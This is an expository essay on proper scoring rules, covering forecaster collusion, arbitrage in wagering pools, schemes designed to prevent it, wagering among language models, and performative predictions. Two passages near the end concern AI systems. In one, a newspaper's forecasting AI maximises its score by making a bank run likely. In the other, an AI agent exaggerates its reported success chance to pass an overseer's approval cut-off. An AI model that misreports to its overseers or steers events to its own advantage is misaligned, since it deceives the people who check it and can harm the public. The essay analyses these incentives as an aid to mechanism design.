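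Each member might be tempted to lie to the rest of the coalition. Under the sharing rule, a member receives what her claimed belief would have earned, plus an equal share of the gain. Since the gain grows with disagreement, she benefits from exaggerating her disagreement. In the first example, if the forecaster who believes 0.6 knows that the others will say 0.2 and 0.4, her best claim is about 0.69. This raises her expected benefit from joining the coalition from 2.7 cents to 3.2 cents.

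In a doctoral thesis with the same title as the paper, Chun (2011) showed that honesty within the coalition can still be an equilibrium under the quadratic rule. The main assumption is that each member expects the average belief of the others to equal her own, so she has no reason to exaggerate in either direction. This assumption fits people who don't know what the others think and have no reason to suppose that they lean one way, but not people who already know who is the optimist and who is the pessimist.

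Paying forecasters for doing better than one another doesn't prevent collusion either. Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive scoring rule pays each forecaster her own score minus the average score of everyone in the group. The payments always add to zero, so a coalition of everyone gains nothing. But Chun and Shachter show that a smaller coalition can gain at the expense of the others. If the three forecasters who believe 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 belong to a group of five, they can raise their total payment by 3.2 cents, whatever the other two report.

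When all forecasters stake the same amount, the coalition keeps a share of its original gain equal to the share of forecasters outside it. Chun and Shachter find that in a large population whose beliefs look alike in advance, a coalition of half the forecasters has the highest expected total gain, but under separate payments it is best for everyone to join. Arbitrage is also possible under market scoring rules if an outsider trades before each member and the outsiders' reports do not depend on the members' actions.

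### What an intermediary can take

Forecasters can be part of a coalition without knowing it. Chun and Shachter imagine a web portal that collects forecasts on behalf of a principal. The portal promises to pay each user what her forecast would have earned from the principal, but submits the common report q for all of them and keeps the difference. In the first example, it makes 8 cents on the question whatever the weather, and its operator doesn't need to know any meteorology. Users still have the same reason to be honest, because the portal pays them by a strictly proper rule.

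A single forecaster can make the same profit by hiring experts. Suppose the principal pays her by the quadratic rule, and she pays each of three experts a third of the score their forecast would earn. If the experts forecast 10%, 25% and 70%, she reports 35% and keeps 6.5 cents in every outcome. She can also pay larger shares to the experts she trusts more, using the same shares as weights when she averages the slopes of G.

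An intermediary with strong views of her own might instead submit her own belief in place of every client's forecast. Chun and Shachter note that this maximises her expected profit, but it exposes her to a possible loss, which submitting q does not.

### What the principal loses

When the principal pays each forecaster separately, the extra money comes from her. She also loses information. If three forecasters all report 0.4 when their honest reports would have ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, she may think they agree and put too much confidence in the result. She might have asked more people if she had known they disagreed. She also can't give more weight to the forecaster she trusts most, or learn from the outcomes who is most accurate.

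Collusion does the least harm when the principal only wants the plain average and pays by the quadratic rule, because a coalition that maximises its guaranteed gain then reports the number she would have calculated herself. This case is common because, as Neyman notes, averaging is the most widely used way to combine forecasts. In their paper on aggregation, Neyman and Roughgarden suggest that a principal who expects collusion should choose the scoring rule that matches her preferred way of combining forecasts. For example, she would use the logarithmic rule if she wanted to average log-odds.

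Their suggestion helps only if the colluders report the exact average of their own beliefs. In the example with beliefs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the true average is 0.6, but another coalition might prefer to report 0.55 or 0.63, and the principal could not tell the difference. If only some forecasters collude and they report their own exact average, she can still recover the plain average of all the forecasters' beliefs under the quadratic rule. However, she pays more for it than she would have for honest reports, which would also have shown her how much the forecasters disagreed.

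Collusion requires communication and trust, which may be hard to arrange among strangers. But Freeman and colleagues point out that principals often put forecasters in small groups to discuss a question before they report. Sharing information this way can improve their forecasts, but also gives them a chance to collude.

### A lone bettor in a wagering pool

In a wagering pool, the same average gives a single person a riskless profit without anyone else's cooperation. Each bettor reports a probability and puts up a stake, and the pool redistributes the stakes once the outcome is known. Lambert and colleagues introduced the weighted-score version in 2008. If bettor i stakes wᵢ, the others stake W₋ᵢ in total and everyone together stakes W, her net payment is

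(wᵢW₋ᵢ/W) × (her score − the average score of the others, weighted by their stakes)

The scores come from a strictly proper rule and lie between 0 and 1, so nobody loses more than her stake. Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, use this formula to show why the pool encourages honesty. Once the others have reported, a forecaster's payment is a strictly proper rule in her own report. The net payments add up to zero, so the organiser never has to contribute money.

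Suppose three bettors stake a dollar each, and two of them report 0.2 and 0.8. Under the quadratic rule, those two score 0.66 on average whether or not it rains. If the third bettor reports 0.5, she scores 0.75 either way and nets two thirds of the 0.09 difference, or 6 cents. The calculation is the same as the coalition's, except that she averages other people's reports and keeps the gain herself.

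Reporting 0.5 earns her a riskless 6 cents, but it isn't safe compared with honesty unless she really believes the chance of rain is 0.5. If she believes it is 0.8, an honest report earns her 20 cents if it rains and loses her 20 cents if it stays dry, for an expected profit of 12 cents. Reporting 0.5 halves that expected profit and, if it rains, leaves her 14 cents worse off than an honest report would.

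Her certain profit comes from the other two bettors. Without her, the one who was wrong would have paid the other 30 cents. With her, that bettor loses 33 cents and the other wins only 27. She takes 3 cents from each of them in either outcome and contributes no information about the weather. In *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen, Devanur and colleagues describe this as free money that bettors make available to others when they "agree to disagree", and point out that the rewards don't necessarily go to the most informed and accurate participants.

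A designer who removes the riskless profit must give up some other property of the pool. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2015), in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms*, proved that the pool based on the quadratic rule is essentially the only budget-balanced scheme that meets four natural conditions. Two of these are that bettors' identities don't matter and that nobody gains by splitting her stake among fake accounts. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, adapt the pool to combine predictions from several language models, and only one of their two versions rules out riskless profit.

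To make the profit, a lone bettor also needs to know roughly what the others will report. If they report 0.2 and 0.8, any report from 0.417 to 0.583 guarantees her a profit, so she has some room for error. But if she reports 0.5 and they report 0.7 and 0.9, she loses 13 cents when it rains. A coalition under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule doesn't have this problem, because its gain depends only on its members' beliefs, which they can tell one another.

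## Can payments be designed so that collusion is never safe?

A principal can pay forecasters so that honesty is strictly best for each of them and no coalition can gain in one outcome without losing in another. In 2011, Chun and Shachter thought it unlikely that a strictly proper scheme could do this. Neyman and Roughgarden found one ten years later. But some joint misreports still carry no risk under their scheme, and colluders willing to gamble can expect large gains.

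Two forecasters cannot safely collude if each is paid her own score minus the other's. With three or more forecasters, payments that add up to zero, as under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, prevent the whole group from gaining but do not prevent smaller groups from doing so.

### A rule for reports that avoid the extremes

Freeman and colleagues made the first progress with a strictly proper scheme they call Mᵏ, where k is an even number that the principal chooses. Let u be the sum of all n reports minus n/2. A forecaster who reports qᵢ receives

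uᵏ + k(x − qᵢ)uᵏ⁻¹

where x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If we hold the other reports fixed, this is the tangent construction from the Savage representation, with uᵏ as the convex function G. An even power is strictly convex, so honesty is the unique best report.

Now take a coalition of c members whose reports add up to s. If it rains, their total payment is

c uᵏ + k(c − s)uᵏ⁻¹

The total depends only on the sum of the reports, s. If the total rises with s in rain and falls with s in dry weather, any change in s costs the coalition money in one of the two outcomes. Freeman and colleagues prove that this happens whenever every report lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε and k is greater than (n + 2)/(2ε).

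Limits on reports are not unusual. Freeman and colleagues mention the prediction market PredictIt, which doesn't allow trades below 1 cent or above 99 cents, and systems based on the logarithmic rule often have similar limits to avoid infinite losses. A forecaster with a more extreme belief would choose the nearest report allowed.

The main difficulty is the size of the payments. For five forecasters and reports between 0.1 and 0.9, the bound requires k to be above 35, and payments can be on the order of 2.5³⁵, or about 8.5 × 10¹³ dollars. Scaling all payments down would shrink the largest ones, but payments are already negligible when the average report is near one half. With k = 36 and a sum of reports within 0.2 of 2.5, each forecaster receives less than 10⁻²⁰ dollars and so has no practical reason to report carefully.

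The bound is much stricter than it needs to be, however. In rain, the slope of the coalition's total with respect to s is

k uᵏ⁻²[(c − 1)u + (k − 1)(c − s)]

and the published proof drops several helpful terms from the bracket. Keeping them shows that k = 4 is enough for five forecasters with reports between 0.1 and 0.9, and payments then range only from about −$13 to $19. The cost comes back when the group is larger or the limits are looser. Five forecasters with reports between 0.01 and 0.99 need k = 26, and the largest payments exceed ten billion dollars. Twenty forecasters with the original limits need k = 40, and the largest payments exceed 10³⁶ dollars.

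Without limits on the reports, a coalition can sometimes gain. Suppose k = 2, three forecasters report 0 and two others believe 0.98. If those two report 0.97, each gets $1.40 instead of $1.35 in dry weather and $0.28 instead of $0.27 in rain. (Freeman and colleagues give this example but omit a factor of two, which changes the amounts but not the conclusion.) With only three forecasters, k = 2 works without any limits, because the bracket is then positive unless everyone reports zero.

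Mᵏ can also pay a wrong forecaster more than a right one. With k = 2 and reports of 0, 1 and 1, the forecaster who ruled out rain gets $1.25 if it rains, and the two who were certain of it get $0.25 each. This doesn't contradict strict properness, since the first forecaster would have received $2.25 by reporting 1. But a principal who wants to reward accuracy would be unlikely to accept this. Mᵏ lacks what Freeman and colleagues call "weak distinguishability", which requires that someone who was certain and right always earns more than someone who was certain and wrong.

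### Offering only two choices

Freeman and colleagues then drop strict properness and find that, when the principal pays everyone separately by the same proper scoring rule, the rule prevents arbitrage exactly when it offers at most two choices. A choice is a pair of payments, one for rain and one for dry weather, and a forecaster's report selects the pair that is best for someone with that belief. The rule that pays a dollar for favouring the right side of one half offers two choices, while the quadratic rule offers infinitely many.

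With two choices, a coalition can change its total only by changing how many members take the choice that pays more in rain. If more take it, the total falls in dry weather, and if fewer take it, the total falls in rain.

Adding a third choice can make collusion safe. Suppose forecasters who report less than 0.3 get a dollar if it stays dry, those who report more than 0.7 get a dollar if it rains, and everyone in between gets 70 cents either way. This rule is proper. Two forecasters who believe 0.1 and 0.9 earn a total of one dollar if they report honestly, but $1.40 if they both report 0.5, whether or not it rains. When the middle choice pays different amounts in the two outcomes, the coalition may need a particular mix of optimists and pessimists, so the theorem assumes that the group can be large enough to contain one.

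A principal who uses a two-choice rule learns only which side of a threshold each belief is on. She can set the threshold anywhere. For example, if she needs to know whether the chance of rain is above 20%, she can offer a choice between 80 cents if it rains and 20 cents if it doesn't. That may be enough for a single decision, but not if she wants a probability.

### Paying everyone for the median report

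The principal can get exact probabilities by scoring the median report with a strictly proper rule and paying everyone that score. The number of forecasters should be odd so that there is a single middle report. Since everyone receives the same amount, a coalition can change its total only by moving the median. A different median pays less in at least one outcome, because no report beats another in every outcome under a strictly proper rule.

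Suppose two of three forecasters report 0.3 and 0.7. If the third believes 0.6 and reports it, her report is the median, and a misreport would lower her expected payment. If the others instead report 0.2 and 0.3, the median is 0.3 whether she reports 0.6 or 0.9, so that misreport costs her nothing. When she doesn't know the others' reports, 0.6 is the only report she can be sure not to regret. The median rule is therefore weakly dominant proper, as defined earlier.

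But the median rule pays good and bad forecasters the same. In a large group, a forecaster rarely determines the median, so she has little financial reason to do research.

Freeman and colleagues therefore combine it with a two-choice rule. Each forecaster gets her own two-choice payment plus a small share of the median's score. For the one-dollar rule and a median score between 0 and 1, the share is 1/(n + 1), so three forecasters each receive a quarter of the median's score. The combined scheme is free of arbitrage and weakly dominant proper. A forecaster who was certain and correct now earns more than one who was certain and wrong.

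Each forecaster's share of the median's score has to be small. Suppose each of three forecasters received the median's full quadratic score, and their beliefs were 1, 1 and 0. Honest reports would bring them $5 in total if it rained and $1 if it stayed dry. If they all reported 0.5, those totals would rise to $5.25 and $2.25. With a quarter of the median's score, the same misreport lowers their total in dry weather from $1 to about $0.56. The small share also makes the reward for precision very small. A forecaster who believes 0.8 and reports 0.9 expects to lose at most a quarter of a cent, and only if she determines the median.

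All these schemes are for yes/no events, but Freeman and colleagues extend them to more outcomes by splitting the question into a series of yes/no questions. The principal pays for forecasts of whether the first outcome will occur. If it doesn't, she also pays for forecasts of whether the second will occur assuming the first won't, and so on through the list.

### A strictly proper scheme without arbitrage

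Neyman and Roughgarden keep strict properness and allow every report from 0 to 1. They start with the quadratic score s(q, x) = 1 − 2(q − x)² and pay forecaster i

s(qᵢ, x) − (n − 1)² s(q̄, x) + α r

where q̄ is the average report of the other n − 1 forecasters, r is the probability that this average gives to the outcome that occurs, and α is a constant. For a yes/no event, α must be either negative or at least 4(n − 1)². In general, the second bound is 2(n − 1)² times the number of outcomes. The scheme is strictly proper because a forecaster's own report affects only the first term.

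The multiplier (n − 1)² looks arbitrary, but it makes the squares cancel. Suppose it rains, and let aᵢ = 1 − qᵢ be forecaster i's error and A the sum of everyone's errors. The average error of the others is (A − aᵢ)/(n − 1), so apart from a constant the first two terms are

−2aᵢ² + 2(A − aᵢ)² = 2A² − 4Aaᵢ

Under separate quadratic payments, a coalition gains by reporting its average because that reduces the sum of the members' squared errors. Here each error enters the payments linearly, so a coalition's total payment depends on the sum of its errors, not on how they are spread among the members.

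For example, let n = 3 and α = −1. If the forecasters report 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and it rains, they get −$2.78, −$1.24 and $0.30, or −$3.72 in total. If they all report 0.4, each gets −$1.24, and the total is still −$3.72. In dry weather, the total is −$7.92 in both cases. (The principal can add a fixed amount to every payment to avoid charging the forecasters.)

The last term, α r, ensures that changing the average report also costs a coalition money in one of the outcomes. If α is negative, raising the average report lowers the coalition's total in rain and raises it in dry weather. In the example, if everyone reports 0.5 instead of 0.4, the total goes from −$3.72 to −$6 in rain and from −$7.92 to −$6 in dry weather. If α is at least 4(n − 1)², the directions are reversed. Without this term, collusion can be safe when all but two forecasters give an outcome zero probability. Suppose α = 0,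 one of three forecasters is certain that it will stay dry, and the other two believe 0.5. If those two report 0.4, they get 80 cents more in total if it rains and the same as before if it doesn't.

A negative α seems the better choice for yes/no events, because a forecaster who was closer to the truth then always earns more than one who was further away. With α = 16 and reports of 0, 1 and 1, the forecaster who ruled out rain gets $11 if it rains and the other two get $7. The resemblance to Mᵏ is no coincidence. If the principal doubles the payments of M² and adds a constant, she gets this formula with α = 2n(n − 1), which is too small to satisfy the condition when there are more than two forecasters. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary, which is why M² still works for three.)

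The payments grow much more slowly than under Mᵏ, but still with the square of the number of forecasters. With ten forecasters, the multiplier is 81 and payments span about $164, yet a misreport of ten percentage points costs only 2 cents on average. If the principal scales the payments to fit within a dollar, the same misreport costs about a hundredth of a cent, compared with one cent under the ordinary quadratic rule.

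### Collusion that costs nothing

The forecasters who believe 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 neither gain nor lose as a coalition by all reporting 0.4, and this joint misreport is safe in every outcome. They can therefore hide their disagreement from the principal without losing money, and a small bribe or a wish to look united would be enough to persuade them to do so. The same is true under Mᵏ, where only the sum of the reports matters, and under the median rule, where only the middle report matters.

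For a yes/no event such as rain, no scheme with continuous payments can rule out safe collusion. If everyone else's reports are held fixed, two forecasters' total payment when it rains depends continuously on their two reports, so two different pairs of reports must give the same total. (If we go from one pair to another by two separate routes, the total passes through every value in between on both routes.) One of those pairs pays at least as much as the other when it's dry. If the forecasters' true beliefs are the other pair, they can report this one instead without risking a lower total. A designer can stop coalitions from gaining in this way, but she can't make every joint misreport risky.

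### Gains in expectation

A coalition may also accept some risk. Neyman and Roughgarden say that a scheme allows expected arbitrage if a coalition can misreport jointly so that at least one member thinks its expected total payment rises and no member thinks it falls. Their own scheme allows expected arbitrage whenever there are more than two forecasters.

In one example, three forecasters all believe that the chance of rain is one half, and α = −1. If they all report honestly, each gets −$2 whether or not it rains. If they all claim to be certain of rain, each gets −$4 if it rains and $3 if it doesn't, or −$0.50 on average. Each is then $1.50 better off on average than with honest reports, but $2 worse off if it rains.

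Neyman's thesis gives a more extreme example, in which three forecasters are all certain of rain. If they report this honestly, each expects −$4. If they all claim to be certain of dry weather, each expects $3. The false report would leave them worse off only if it stayed dry, which they consider impossible, so they believe that each of them gains $7 over honest reporting without any risk.

This happens because the multiplier is large. With three forecasters, the scheme penalises each of them for the accuracy of the other two's average four times as heavily as it rewards her for her own accuracy. Each gains by being accurate herself, but the group gains when everyone is wrong. The forecasters need some way to enforce their agreement, since one who broke it and honestly reported rain would expect to earn $5 instead of $3. Colluders face this problem under any strictly proper scheme.

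Colluders need hardly any computation to find their best reports. For a coalition of three or more, the total payment in each outcome is an upward-opening parabola in the sum of the reports. The expected total is too, so it is highest when everyone reports 0 or everyone reports 1. Members who hold the same belief only have to compare these two options.

The median rule is free of expected arbitrage. The median can rise only if at least one member whose belief is at or below it reports something above it, and she expects the change to lower the coalition's payment. The same argument applies to lowering the median. But the median rule isn't strictly proper. Whether a strictly proper scheme without expected arbitrage exists for three or more forecasters was still an open question in Neyman's 2024 thesis.

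The thesis also defines a stronger condition, which lets members agree in advance on how to divide the money. A scheme admits redistributional arbitrage if a coalition can misreport and share its total so that at least one member expects to do better than under honesty and none expects to do worse. Neyman proves that every scheme with expected arbitrage also admits redistributional arbitrage, because members can use the sharing rule described earlier and split the coalition's gain or loss equally. He leaves open whether any strictly proper scheme can avoid redistributional arbitrage.

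The definition is too broad for this question to be interesting. It doesn't require anyone to misreport, so two honest forecasters who disagree can meet it by making a side bet on the weather. Both expect to win, and the bet doesn't change their combined total. No payment scheme can prevent that. A useful definition would count only the gains that forecasters couldn't get from a side bet while reporting honestly.

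### Random pairs and rings

Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, claims to have solved the problem by randomisation. In his first scheme, the principal collects the reports, then pairs the forecasters at random and pays each her own quadratic score minus her partner's. In the second, the principal arranges the forecasters in a random ring and pays each her own score minus that of the forecaster before her. Both schemes are strictly proper, because a forecaster can't affect the score subtracted from hers.

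Neither scheme prevents arbitrage, however. The proof for pairs considers two colluders who are paired with each other, so their total is always zero. But with four forecasters, two colluders end up in different pairs with probability 2/3. Suppose they believe 0.2 and 0.6 and both report 0.4. With scores of 1 − (q − x)², this raises the sum of their own scores by 8 cents whether or not it rains. They keep all 8 cents if they have different partners, and their total is still zero if they are paired together. Since they sometimes gain and never lose, this is arbitrage in the ordinary sense as well as in expectation.

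The proof for rings assumes that colluders sit next to each other. In a ring of four, two colluders sit opposite each other with probability 1/3, and then they gain the full 8 cents. If they sit side by side, one of their scores cancels out, and averaging may raise or lower their total. Averaged over all possible rings, they gain 5.3 cents whether or not it rains. So the ring adds some risk, but the colluders still have expected arbitrage.

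On average over the random draw, both schemes pay each forecaster her own score minus the average score of the others. This is Kilgour and Gerchak's competitive rule apart from a constant factor, so smaller coalitions can exploit both schemes in the same way. With m forecasters, a coalition of c keeps (m − c)/(m − 1) of what it would gain under separate payments.

Edwards leaves open whether a scheme without randomisation could prevent expected arbitrage. But if a randomised scheme could, so could one without randomisation, because the principal could pay everyone their average payment over all possible draws instead of making a draw. Expected payments would stay the same, and both strict properness and expected arbitrage depend only on them.

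Edwards discusses one exception, in which all the forecasters hold the same belief and agree to report something else. He argues that the agreement is unstable because each forecaster would gain by breaking it. The same is true of collusion under separate quadratic payments, so his argument doesn't show that random pairs or rings are safer.

### Removing a lone bettor's riskless profit

In a wagering pool that compares each bettor's score with the average of the others' scores, a single bettor can make a riskless profit by reporting an average of the other reports. Chen, Devanur and colleagues removed this opportunity in 2014 with a mechanism that, as Neyman and Roughgarden explain, instead compares a bettor's score with the score of the others' combined forecast.

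In the earlier example, a bettor guaranteed herself a profit by reporting 0.5 when the others reported 0.2 and 0.8 with equal stakes. The others' combined forecast is also 0.5, so under the new comparison she only ties with it, and no other report scores better than 0.5 in both outcomes.

With the change, the pool loses a property called normality, which means that a bettor should expect to earn less when someone else's forecast gets better in her view. Suppose she believes 0.5 while the others still report 0.2 and 0.8. If the one who reported 0.2 switches to 0.5, his forecast now matches her belief. But the average of the others' forecasts moves from 0.5 to 0.65, which is worse in her view, so she expects to earn more.

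### Wagers among language models

Luo and colleagues use the same two comparisons in WALLA, a family of wagering mechanisms for combining predictions from language models. Each model reports probabilities and a wager w, and receives

w × (its score − a baseline − λw)

where λ is a positive constant. In the first variant, WALLA I, the baseline is the average of the other models' scores, weighted by their wagers. In WALLA II, it is the score of their weighted average prediction. Since a model can't affect its own baseline, honest prediction is strictly best for any positive wager. The mechanism then uses the wagers as weights to combine the predictions.

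The term λw acts as a fee that rises with the wager. In the older weighted-score pool, a participant that expects to beat the average should bet as much as it can, and one that doesn't should bet nothing. In WALLA, the best wager is the model's expected advantage over the baseline divided by 2λ, or zero if that advantage is negative. A model with a small expected advantage therefore gets a small weight.

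WALLA I keeps normality but allows a riskless profit, while WALLA II rules out the profit but gives up normality. The fee keeps the profit small. If the others report 0.2 and 0.8 with equal wagers and λ = 1/2, a model that reports 0.5 has a guaranteed advantage of 0.09 under WALLA I. Its best wager is 0.09, which brings a profit of about 0.004. The designer may have to contribute money, but with scores between 0 and 1 and this value of λ, she contributes at most half a unit per question, however many models take part.

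WALLA II doesn't prevent collusion, because its "no arbitrage" property only concerns what a single participant can guarantee itself. Suppose three participants wager a dollar each and believe 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If they all report 0.4 instead, their total payment rises by 6 cents in either outcome. This example shows that comparing each participant with the others' average isn't enough to stop the whole group from colluding, although Neyman suggests that the 2014 mechanism does stop it.

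Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four open language models of seven to nine billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and trained a small neural network for each one to set the model's wager from its internal state. In one experiment, eight copies of Aloe, a medical model, answered questions about biomedical research, and only one randomly chosen copy saw the relevant abstract. Aloe answers 87.6% correctly with the abstract and 63.1% without it. A plain average of the eight copies' predictions was correct on 67.2% of questions, compared with 87.1% for WALLA I and 86.0% for WALLA II. The networks had learned to bet when their copy had seen the abstract and to keep the wager close to zero when it hadn't.

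The advantage was smaller with four different models and no extra information. On medical exam questions, the two variants got 81.2% and 81.0% right, compared with 79.8% for the best single model and 82.7% for a centralised method with access to every model's internal state. On a general knowledge test, they did about as well as the best single model. WALLA also performed less well with large groups on a synthetic forecasting task where only one copy had the evidence. Its error, measured by divergence from the correct probabilities, grew nearly sixfold when the number of copies rose from four to twelve, while the centralised method's error grew by less than half.

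These experiments tested how well the wagers work as weights, but not whether the payments discourage lying. The models' predictions were fixed, so no model could misreport or collude. The learned wagers also did not always benefit the models that made them. On the general knowledge test, all four models lost money on average, while a model that never wagered would have lost nothing. Two of the four losses were within the margin of error.

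## What if the forecaster has a stake in the outcome or can influence it?

A stake in the outcome does not by itself give a forecaster a reason to misreport. Suppose an umbrella seller earns an extra $100 when it rains. If her forecast affects neither the weather nor her sales, she gets the same $100 on a rainy day whatever she reports, so honesty still maximizes her expected payment under a strictly proper rule. If she is risk-averse, though, she might shade her forecast to insure herself against dry days. She may also have a reason to misreport when her report changes the probability of the event or when someone bases a decision on it.

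### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast of a bank run can lead depositors to withdraw their money, and a forecast of high inflation can lead people to buy now and push prices up. Machine-learning researchers call such predictions performative. Suppose that after a public report of q, the probability of the event becomes

f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

The only accurate report is 0.5, because any other report moves the probability to a number different from the one reported. Under the quadratic rule, reporting 0.5 pays $0.75 whether or not the event happens. If the forecaster reports 1 instead, the probability rises to 0.9, so she has a 90% chance of getting a dollar and otherwise gets nothing, an average of $0.90. Reporting 0 makes the event unlikely and pays the same on average. Her expected payment for reporting q is 0.75 + 0.6(q − 0.5)² dollars, which is lowest when she reports accurately.

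Reporting 1 is profitable here but not safe, because one time in ten she gets nothing when an honest report would have paid her 75 cents. The risk shrinks as her influence grows, and it disappears if a report of 1 makes the event certain. She then collects the full dollar with an accurate report, having used the forecast to make the event more predictable without lying about its probability.

The incentive comes from the score itself. A forecaster who has reported 0.7 receives $0.91 if the event happens and $0.51 if it does not, which gives her a 40-cent stake in the event. For a general proper rule, this stake is G′(q), the slope of the convex function from the Savage representation. Her expected payment is G(q) + G′(q)(f(q) − q), and its slope is

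G″(q)(f(q) − q) + G′(q)f′(q)

The first term gives her an incentive to report accurately, and the second gives her an incentive to push the event in the direction that benefits her. The first term is zero when her report is accurate, so an accurate report other than 0 or 1 can be optimal only if the second term is also zero. This happens when a small change in her report has no effect on the event or when she has no stake in it. Under the quadratic rule, she has no stake only when she reports one half, but in the example that report is a minimum of her expected payoff.

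*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees accurate reports when the forecast can influence the outcome. Let f be the function that maps each report to the outcome probabilities that result from it. For any strictly proper rule and any forecast that gives every outcome some chance, there is an f for which that forecast is the only accurate one, yet another report has a higher expected score. Such failures are also typical. If f is a smooth function drawn at random from a suitably spread-out distribution, then with probability 1 no accurate report that gives every outcome some chance is optimal.

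### How inaccurate is the best report?

Setting the slope of the expected payment to zero gives the error of the best report:

q − f(q) = f′(q)G′(q)/G″(q)

For the quadratic rule, the right-hand side is f′(q)(q − 1/2), so the error is at most half the steepest slope of f. For the logarithmic rule, the error is at most about 0.22 times that slope. Oesterheld and colleagues prove similar bounds for any number of outcomes.

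A small amount of influence produces a small error. If a report of q makes the event's true probability f(q) = 0.56 + 0.2q, the accurate report is 0.7. The report that pays the most on average is about 0.767, which makes the true probability about 0.713. This misreport gains the forecaster only 0.3 cents on average, and it isn't safe, because she ends up 10 cents worse off than with the accurate report if the event doesn't happen.

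In a simulation, Oesterheld and colleagues generated random linear functions for questions with five outcomes and calculated the best report under the quadratic rule. Over 948 runs, the distance between the reported and resulting probabilities (the square root of the sum of squared differences) averaged 0.10, and it was above 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. These functions don't come from any real market or newspaper, so the results only show that large errors don't require an unusual function.

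When several forecasts would be accurate, the forecaster can also choose among them. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The chance of a run depends on the published forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. Under the quadratic rule, 10% and 90% each pay $0.91 on average, and 60% pays $0.76. But a report of 100% pays the most on average, about $0.95, because it raises the chance of a run to 94.6%. The system therefore does best by making a run very likely, even though the newspaper could have printed an accurate forecast of 10%. The 100% report is again a gamble, because if no run occurs the system earns nothing, while the 10% forecast would have earned $0.99.

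### Restoring accuracy

For a yes/no event, the principal can make the error as small as she likes by choosing G so that G′(q) = e^(Kq) with a large enough K. The ratio G′/G″ is then 1/K, and the error is at most the steepest slope of f divided by K. If that slope is 0.5 and she wants to keep the error within one percentage point, she needs K = 50. A small misreport then lowers the expected score about 4,000 times as much near two thirds as near one half. A forecaster would have little reason to be careful with probabilities near one half, and an AI system trained on such a score might never learn to predict them well.

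Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule that guarantees a small error for a yes/no event has stakes that vary exponentially. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small if all the principal knows about f is a limit on its slope.

Even under a rule with a tiny error, the forecaster still prefers some accurate forecasts to others. With the exponential rule, the newspaper's system would forecast close to 90%, because G rises with the reported probability of a run. The principal could use the mirror image of the rule to steer the system towards 10%, but then she would be deciding which outcome to encourage.

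The forecaster's reports become accurate again if she treats the probability as fixed when she chooses them. Suppose she publishes a forecast, observes the resulting probability, and reports that number next, ignoring the effect of the new report. Starting from 1 in the first example, she would report 0.9, then 0.82, then 0.756, and eventually approach 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove convergence for a related training method that adjusts the forecast in small steps. They also show that a prediction market comes close to an accurate forecast when each trader has too little weight to move the market much. If several forecasts would be accurate, the one reached depends on the starting point, not on which scores best.

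### Audits and fixed pay

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asks whether audits can stop forecasters from influencing events. In one version of the model, the event initially has probability p, and a report of q moves that probability a fraction α of the way from p to q. Setting p = 0.5 and α = 0.8 gives the first example. An auditor may catch a misreport and impose a fine. Chan assumes that larger misreports are easier to catch, so the expected fine can be written as (m/2)(q − p)², where m combines the chance of detection with the size of the fine.

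In the example, the forecaster gains 0.6(q − 0.5)² by misreporting, so audits make honesty optimal once m is above 1.2. But this works only because p is exactly one half. If p = 0.6, her best report under the quadratic rule is

0.6 + 0.16/(m − 1.2)

provided that m is above 1.2 and the result is at most 1. She reports about 0.69 when m = 3 and 0.62 when m = 10, and no finite fine brings her all the way to 0.6. The expected fine for a tiny exaggeration is proportional to its square, but the gain is proportional to the exaggeration itself. Chan proves that the same failure occurs under every strictly proper rule whenever p is not 0, 0.5 or 1. These misreports are never safe, because the forecaster risks both a worse score and a fine.

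Chan proposes paying the forecaster a fixed salary and keeping the audits. The forecaster then has no stake in the event and minimises her expected fine by reporting p. But the auditor must be able to tell how far the report was from p, and Chan acknowledges that a false forecast may look as plausible as a true one. It is also unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm. If the audits stop, every report becomes safe, as under any constant payment.

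Another problem with the remedy is that Chan's honest report is the probability before publication. In another version of the model, extreme forecasts make the event less predictable, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. If the initial probability is 0.9 and the forecaster reports 0.9, the probability falls to 0.64. A forecast of about 0.78 would be accurate after publication, but the forecaster risks a fine for giving it under Chan's scheme.

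### Why a small lie across a cut-off pays

A forecast that has no effect on an event can still determine whether someone gets a loan or permission to act. Suppose a software agent reports the chance that a proposed action will succeed, and an overseer permits the action if the reported chance is at or above a cut-off. The agent also receives a quadratic score for its report, and permission is worth b dollars to the agent.

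An agent whose belief is d below the cut-off loses d² in expected score by exaggerating just enough to reach it, but gains b. The agent therefore benefits from lying whenever d is smaller than √b. With b = 0.09, this includes every agent less than 30 percentage points below the cut-off. Halving the exaggeration cuts the loss to a quarter, but the gain stays the same. If the overseer multiplies the score by 100, this range narrows to three percentage points, but no finite multiple eliminates it.

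The smallest of these lies are also safe in every outcome. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7 and the agent believes 0.69. If the action succeeds, reporting 0.7 earns the agent a higher score and the prize. If the action fails, its score is 1.4 cents lower, but the agent still gains overall because the prize is 9 cents. The proof that a lone forecaster cannot misreport safely does not apply here, because the agent values permission, which depends on its report.

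*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) suggests that the overseer should expect the lies and set the cut-off accordingly. Suppose she wants to approve actions with at least a 40% chance of success, and permission is worth 0.09 to the agent. If she sets the cut-off at 0.4, every agent that believes the chance is 0.1 or more will claim at least 0.4. If she sets it at 0.7, an agent that believes the chance is 0.4 would lose 0.3² = 0.09 in expected score by claiming 0.7, exactly what permission is worth. Only agents that believe the chance is at least 0.4 will then reach the cut-off, so she approves the same actions she would if she could see their beliefs.

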